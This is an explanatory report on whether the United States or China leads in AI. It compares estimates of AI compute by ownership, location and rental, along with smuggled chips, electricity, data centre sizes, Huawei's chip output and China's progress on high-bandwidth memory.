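# Chips and capital against energy, talent and robotics: what decides whether the United States or China leads in AI

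## What does it mean to lead in AI, and what does it take?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat leadership in it as a source of economic and military strength. Their advantages differ, and American companies have most of the chips and money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to sites in the United States and about 10% to sites in China. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, among the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years.

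China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, trains a very large share of the world's AI researchers and installs more industrial robots than any other country. In *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution essay, Dan Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. About 80% of the capacity China added in 2025 was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity over a year than their rated capacity suggests, but the difference in pace is still very large.

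Forecasting from these facts requires deciding which inputs matter most, and when. A chip shortage holds Chinese developers back today, while a lack of electricity could do the same to American developers in a few years. Chan reports that American industry leaders increasingly warn of this.

The American developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are start-ups that build models, while Alibaba develops its Qwen models alongside a large cloud business. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, SMIC is the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, and Unitree makes humanoid robots. The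 Chinese government sets national targets for the use of AI, and the US government uses export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

### Three meanings of leadership

People mean different things by leading in AI. Most often, they mean that a country's developers have the most capable models. Wang uses this sense when he gives the United States an "undisputed lead", because he puts its laboratories six to nine months ahead. Such a lead matters most if it becomes an advantage that a rival cannot undo. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, describes American strategy as a bet that it will. According to the bank, the Biden administration acted on a strong version of this belief. It thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to match people at most intellectual work, was possible, and that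 the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line because competitors can replicate whatever the leader builds, and cites the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a lead's value depends on what its holder can do before the rival catches up. A country whose AI speeds up its own AI research might stretch a lead of months into a longer one.

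Other analysts judge leadership by how widely an economy uses AI. Chan ends his testimony by arguing that the long-run winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. Charlie Campbell (2026), in the *Time* article *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, suggests that China's emphasis on scale, speed and adoption may prove decisive. JPMorganChase, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that in periods such as the Industrial Revolution the spread of new tools could matter as much as their invention. The bank also reasons that a model 90 percent as capable and far cheaper to run will win most ordinary business.

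Wide use of AI is hard to measure. China's State Council, in its "AI+" policy document of August 2025, wants AI agents, applications and devices to pass 70% "penetration" of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes these targets as vague and difficult to quantify. Downloads and revenue also rank the two countries differently. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, and Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue figures leave out people who download models and use them for free.

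Leadership can also mean being ahead in physical AI, which acts through machines such as industrial robots, humanoid robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Rhodium Group, a research firm, treats devices, and the magnets and batteries inside them, as layers of the AI industry. It concludes that China is competing "on a different axis" with a focus on deployment. Physical AI has no single leader. China's Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but Chan notes that the industry widely regards Waymo and Tesla as ahead in self-driving, and he credits American firms with the best models for controlling robots. He thinks those firms may struggle to manufacture at Chinese scale. According to Wang, some Chinese researchers believe that joining models to robots is the more effective road to general intelligence. If they are right, a lead in machines would eventually become a lead in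 models, but Wang says he does not know whether they are.

Chan told the committee that China is "running several different AI races": efficiency, adoption, integration with the physical world and self-sufficiency in chips. Adoption and physical integration are themselves forms of leadership. Efficiency and self-sufficiency are mostly responses to a shortage of chips, and Chan attributes the Chinese push for efficient models largely to necessity. Success at either would show that China was coping with the shortage rather than leading in AI.

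### From capital to deployed AI

Leadership in any sense depends on the same chain of inputs, which starts with capital because capital buys chips. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI, which depends on the number of chips, their quality and how long they run.

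AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only rated speed, not how much memory a chip has or how quickly data moves in and out of it, so two fleets with the same count can perform quite differently.

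Chips then need electricity and a building. The industry measures a data centre by the electric power it draws. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or enough for around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including cooling, construction and land. The whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so two descriptions of the same site can differ by hundreds of megawatts depending on which figure they use. The sites Epoch AI followed took, or are projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to reach one gigawatt.

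Constructing a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* The $1.6 billion saving is small compared with the cost of the hardware, which would be about $12 billion for a site of that size at Epoch AI's American rate.

Electricity is a smaller cost still. Epoch AI estimates that an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. It assumes a power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that runs at 71% of capacity and an overhead of 14% for cooling and other losses. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Cheap power therefore saves a developer little, but the developer still needs enough power when the chips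 arrive, because the data centre can't operate without it.

The requirements for chips, capital and power grow together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, have hardware costing $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. A country would have to supply all three at one site, or find a way to spread the work over several.

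AI developers use chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users or researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, the production of artificial training data and basic research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A shortage of chips therefore slows the search for new ideas as well as the training of the next model, and it limits how many customers a developer can serve.

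Deployment is the last link. Developers sell access to their models, build them into software or install them in machines. A country with many factories and device makers has more places to install them. Deployment also strengthens the earlier links, because revenue helps pay for more chips and use generates data that can improve later models.

### Three ways to combine the inputs

Suppose a country's position in AI depended only on chips and power, and one unit of power runs one unit of chips. Country A has 8 units of chips and 4 of power, while Country B has 2 units of chips and 10 of power. An analyst could calculate a single figure for each country by adding the two numbers, multiplying them, or taking the smaller.

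| Rule | Country A (8 chips, 4 power) | Country B (2 chips, 10 power) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Multiply | 32 | 20 | A leads by 1.6 to 1 |
| Take the smallest | 4 | 2 | A leads by 2 to 1 |

Changing only the rule turns a tie into a two-to-one lead. It also changes what one would advise. For country B, an extra unit of power raises the sum by 1 and the product by 2, but leaves the minimum unchanged. An extra unit of chips raises the sum by 1, the product by 10 and the minimum by 1.

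If we add the inputs, plenty of one makes up for a lack of another at a fixed rate. A country with 12 units of power and no chips would then tie with both A and B, even though a data centre can't compute anything without chips. The sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we count power in half-units, B beats A by 22 to 16, whereas the products double to 64 and 40 and their ratio stays the same. Averages have the same problems as sums. Rhodium Group scores semiconductors by averaging its scores for equipment, materials and fabrication, so a country's high score in materials can offset a low score in fabrication, even when that weakness would stop it from making the chips.

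Multiplication describes the relation between researchers and chips fairly well, because more of one only partly makes up for less of the other, and the result is zero if either is missing entirely. A new method that halves the compute a task requires does as much for that task as doubling the chips. Epoch AI, in an analysis of whether laboratories with little compute can out-think better-equipped ones, notes that scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that save a lot of compute when they work. But researchers often need large amounts of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, so the laboratories with the most reason to look for such ideas are the least able to test them.

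*The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reviews compute, energy, data and talent, and argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". Economists call that input the binding constraint. The rule fits chips and power in a data centre well, since neither is useful without the other. But it is in tension with ARI's recommendation that the United States try to lead in every input. If the scarcest input determines the result, a country gains nothing from having more of the others than it needs to make full use of the scarcest one.

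Taking the minimum also requires converting the inputs to a common unit, and the actual conversion rate differs between the two countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 900 per megawatt. China would use part of its power surplus to run less efficient chips.

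Different rules fit different parts of the chain. A data centre's output is limited by its scarcest input, while a research laboratory's is closer to the product of its inputs multiplied together. Addition is easiest to defend for the benefits of separate uses, because a gain from better factory robots does not depend much on a gain from better office software.

Under any of these measures, timing can change which country leads. If country B raised its chips from 2 units to 5 while A added nothing, B would lead on the sum (15 to 12), the product (50 to 32) and the minimum (5 to 4). If A added 3 units of power over the same period, the sums would tie again at 15, and A would still lead on the product (56 to 50) and the minimum (7 to 5). Wang's forecast depended on a similar judgement about timing. He used to think China was better placed in the long run, because with enough compute it would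 have almost every other advantage. He has moved away from that view, partly because the gap in compute keeps widening, and now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

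## How much more computing power does the United States have?

American companies owned about fourteen times as much AI compute as Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The ratio falls to about seven for chips located in each country, and to six or less for all the chips each country's developers can use, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. None of these figures is precise, because smuggled chips go unreported and cloud companies rarely disclose how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

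Published estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary partly because chips can be counted by owner, location or user. If an American cloud company owned 100,000 chips in Johor, Malaysia, and rented them all to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, these methods would assign the chips to the United States, Malaysia and China respectively. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, while Wang, in his Hoover Institution essay, puts it at roughly seven to one. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a RAND estimate of as much as tenfold for clusters of high-performance chips.

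### Chips inside each country

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records can show where the chips go when they leave the island. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of chip locations combines those records with data on the chips that China makes for itself. In that estimate, the United States has 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 and China has roughly 10%, a ratio of about seven to one.

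The American share is growing. The United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and a reliance on weaker chips.

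*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older count, found a smaller gap of five to one, with 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States in 2025 and 15% in China. That dataset covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, so comparing its ratio with the newer one of seven to one doesn't show that the gap has grown. The rise in the American share within Epoch AI's customs data is better evidence that the gap is widening.

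ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead tried to add up every chip that Chinese organisations had obtained, by any means, up to about the end of 2025.

| How China obtained the compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
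| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. It is about 9% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by then, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and Huawei's production largely from Epoch AI's data. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, followed by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 70,500.

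*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The Chinese government had allowed some H200 imports but had not approved them on a large scale. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about a third of the compute ChinaTalk counts inside China. Whether to include it in China's total depends on how one treats Hong Kong and whether chips in storage should count.

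### Owned and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which tracks who owns the leading AI chips, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, about fourteen times as much.

The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. Adding the median to the ownership count raises the Chinese share from about 5% to more than 8% and lowers the US-to-Chinese ratio from fourteen to about eight. The ratio would be about eleven with the low estimate and about five with the high one.

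Other estimates fall within the same wide range. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk adopted that median and added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. News of a single alleged scheme worth $2.6 billion had led it to raise its 2025 figure from 240,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, and equates them with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

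*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet, they amount to at least 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's median. The two figures may be compatible, since Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025 and its upper limit is above 1.3 million.

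Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power AI developers can use, even within one country. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers (those that build the most capable general-purpose models) do not own their chips. Anthropic, for example, has leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, according to Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy.

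### Chips rented abroad

Remote access, meaning the rental of chips in foreign data centres, is the largest unknown in the comparison. ChinaTalk estimates it at about a million H100-equivalents and calls that estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". Sites in Southeast Asia account for most of it, and the biggest variable is a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle. The estimate also includes a multiplier for unreported rentals, which is partly a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

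*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be left for Chinese customers after subtracting what American laboratories rent. At that level, Chinese developers would be using more than half of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. According to the paper, the low figure is more likely if press reports are accurate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying the *South China Morning Post*, gives about a million for 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

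Including rented chips, China could use about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If American developers could use all the rest, they would have had about six times as much computing power as Chinese developers. This is an upper limit, because developers in other countries use some of the remainder. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the Chinese total would put the limit between three and ten times. If China rented another million chips, the limit would fall from six to about four, because American developers could not use those chips at the same time.

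The chips that Chinese developers rent in Southeast Asia are often better than those in China, because they include recent Nvidia models. ChinaTalk doubts that the developers can use them for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader's comment below the article disputes this, and the objection seems sound. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, so if they are all in one building in Malaysia, the distance to Beijing matters little. The commenter suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle.

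In a companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need for everything it does with AI. Business use accounted for the largest share of the compute needed to run finished models, and Corvino put it at about 40% of the American level. Neither Chinese nor Western companies disclose much about that use, and Corvino was also unsure how much compute surveillance and recommendation systems require.

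The two ChinaTalk analysts worked separately and compared results only at the end. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that they converged on 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement makes a much larger or smaller total less likely, but errors in opposite directions could have produced it. For instance, an estimate of demand misses the idle chips that a count of purchases includes. ChinaTalk claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude".

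Companies also buy chips before they can use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* assumes that installing new chips takes about three months, and so estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have worn out.

### Why Chinese figures can show China ahead

A white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, estimates that China has 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States has 31%. CAICT defines this as the capacity of servers with GPUs or other accelerators, and estimates it by multiplying several years of server shipments by the servers' average performance.

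This definition covers far more than the chips that matter for frontier AI. A server with a modest accelerator for analysing video counts towards the total, even if nobody could use it to train a large language model. The method also ignores how well the servers work together and whether anyone is using them. Averages can hide differences in chip quality, which are large enough that China has 18% of chips but 10% of compute. Shipment data can also miss chips that companies such as Google design and install for themselves.

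China's official totals are hard to reconcile with a 39% share today. The government reported 788 exaFLOPS of AI compute in June 2025, according to Tao. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The figure refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit rate, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. Trivium China reported in May 2026 that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS, roughly 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,600 exaFLOPS nationwide. A reader of ChinaTalk's article found a similar figure, 1,590 exaFLOPS, in a government speech about the end of 2025.

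If the newer official total also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, or 8% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. This is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. A 39% share would be 7.8 million, almost five times the official total.

China's official figure for computing power doubled in the second half of 2025, although the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year. China may have built more than IDC expected, or officials may have started to count more machines.

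### What rated speed leaves out

A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. During training, thousands of chips share the work, repeatedly calculating and exchanging results. If the connections between them are slow, the chips sit idle. Memory speed imposes a similar limit when a finished model writes text, because the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory.

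Huawei's chips have been weaker in these respects. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's NVLink, which connects chips to each other, is more than ten times as fast as PCIe 4.0, the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei has developed a faster connection, the Unified Bus, for its CloudMatrix 384 system, but it has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth, and common machine-learning software supports it less well than NVLink.

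The 910C is rated at about 0.76 H100-equivalents. If, for illustration, a training run achieved 40% of peak speed on H100s but only 30% on 910Cs, each 910C would do the work of 0.57 H100s. A count based on rated speed would then overstate its contribution by a third. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's hardware and software an open question until independent testers can examine them. It is also unsure how well smuggled Nvidia chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them.

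Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. As ChinaTalk reports, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China could not use four or ten times as many chips. Adding slower chips works well for serving customers, because each request can be handled separately. It works less well for training a single large model, because every added chip has to exchange results with the others, and in either case China would need to have the extra chips.

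Rated speed understates China's computing power for some purposes. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with low arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before sales stopped in April 2025. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise the compute inside China from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. A single ratio therefore probably understates the American advantage in training and overstates it in inference.

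### The largest data centres

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI sites from satellite images. They identified the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They assumed Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

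Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger data centre in China has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could have 8 to 32 times as much compute. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents early that year, about 8% of the roughly 1.8 million that Epoch AI (2026) expects at Colossus 2 once SpaceX completes its planned buildings.

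At least one Chinese site is probably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of what Colossus 2 has today. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, which would be about a fifth of the completed Colossus 2.

Comparisons of single sites matter most for training, because a large job is easier to run when the chips are close together. They don't measure a country's total computing power. For example, only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold were at Horinger.

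| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, smuggled chips excluded (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Chips owned, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | More than 8% | About 8 to 1 (range 5 to 11) |
| Chips located in the country (Epoch AI) | Deliveries from 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |
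| AI supercomputers located in the country, partial sample (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Chips available for use, rented ones included (ChinaTalk) | About the end of 2025 | At most 86% | 14% | At most 6 to 1 (range 3 to 10) |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | Late 2026 | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents | About 14 to 1 |
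| Colossus 2 against VNET Bayin Ulanqab (Epoch AI) | Late 2026 | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 123,000 H100-equivalents | About 9 to 1 |

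## Can China close the gap in chips?

China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind until at least the end of the decade. Foreign chips could narrow the gap sooner. How much they narrow it depends mainly on which chips the US government lets Chinese companies buy or rent and how well it enforces the rules.

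### Why advanced chips are hard to make

China struggles to make either of an AI chip's two main components in large numbers. The logic die, a piece of silicon of up to about 850 square millimetres, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers and cut the wafers into dies. The industry calls each generation of this process a node. Names such as "7 nanometre" are labels rather than measurements, but a lower number means more transistors fit into the same area, so a die of a given size can do more arithmetic. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

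Much of the difference comes from lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use wavelengths short enough to print very fine lines in one exposure. Export controls have kept them out of mainland China, according to 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026). Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and split fine patterns into several exposures. Each extra exposure needs another mask (the stencil for the pattern), must align almost perfectly with the others and takes more machine time. Factories therefore produce fewer wafers with the same equipment, and more of their chips have defects. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography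 machines until after 2030.

In September, CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the standard memory in computers, announced mass production of a new generation of DRAM made with DUV. According to 黄 (2026), in *11.95纳米，接近全球顶尖！长鑫科技深夜披露，第五代DRAM平台实现量产*, the process uses four exposures to print features with a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres, close to the best in the industry. SK Hynix of South Korea uses EUV for five or six layers of its comparable process. CXMT gets at least 50% more dies from each wafer than before, but that figure counts dies before testing, and 虎嗅网 reports that CXMT's memory still costs more per bit than that of its three larger rivals. CXMT warned investors that it had not yet sold the new products at scale.

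Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone-chip dies usable would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. This probably explains why Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas the older 910C had two of about 665. The smaller dies waste less silicon but hold fewer transistors.

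Stacking makes yield a problem for HBM as well. If a manufacturer stacks 12 memory dies and each layer has a 95% chance of being bonded without a fault, only 54% of the finished stacks would work.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times as much capacity as China in 2025 for making logic wafers at 7 nanometres or better, adjusted for quality. The advantage rose to 170 to 180 times when IFP assumed that 12.5% of Chinese dies and 60% of the others worked. The Chinese yield is the least reliable number in this calculation, because it is the average of two reports that ranged from 5% to 20%. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), IFP estimated an advantage of 3,090 times in 2025, when China made almost none, and projected 70 times for 2026.

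### Huawei's output

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, so its output is a reasonable guide to Chinese production. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by calculating how many chips the company could equip with memory from each source.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile |
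| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Half of them don't use HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but puts less strain on memory. It reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can move data two and a half times as fast and suits the stage when the model writes its answer.

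Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips this year, so Huawei's count is about a quarter of Nvidia's. But Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share is no higher than 6%. The comparison leaves out other designers on both sides, such as Google in the United States and Cambricon in China.

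Huawei could not repeat this year's output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make chips with the combined computing power of around 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, or about 1% of what Nvidia is likely to produce.

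That gap arises because Huawei has less memory and its chips do less arithmetic with each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it does today. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

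Huawei looks better on measures that matter for inference. If output is measured by how fast the chips can read their memory instead of how fast they calculate, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much computing speed from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory speed from either company.

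The lag of three to four years comes from comparing release dates. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. Because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly, the difference in speed can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. Nvidia's B300 is about 7 times as fast as the 950 at low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's next year.

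### CXMT's new memory

In early December, several news outlets reported that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E, the fifth generation of HBM, in November. If the reports are right, China's chipmakers are gaining a domestic supply of their scarcest part just as their stockpile of foreign HBM runs out.

The reports are all based on a single note from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, published on 5 December. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, relayed it the same day, and Korean and Taiwanese outlets followed. Earlier reporting makes the claim plausible. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported small-scale production at the end of August. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a source who expected limited production to start within two months.

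How much usable memory CXMT makes is less certain. Morgan Stanley put the yield at about 40%, while Reuters' sources had given 20 to 30%. 장 (2026) reports in *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* that Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, estimated about 25% after final testing. The banks may have measured yield at different stages, since a stack can pass an early inspection and fail a later one. SK Hynix achieves about 70% today, but 장 cites reports that SK Hynix and Samsung managed only 10 to 20% when they began in 2024. CXMT aims for 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

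The product is also slower than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests, while Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4. CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E memory for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026). More than 80% of the AI chips China ships that year would have to use other memory. If the 800,000 were all Huawei chips, with speeds between those of the 950 and its planned successor, they would amount to 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most 3.5% of Nvidia's production this year.

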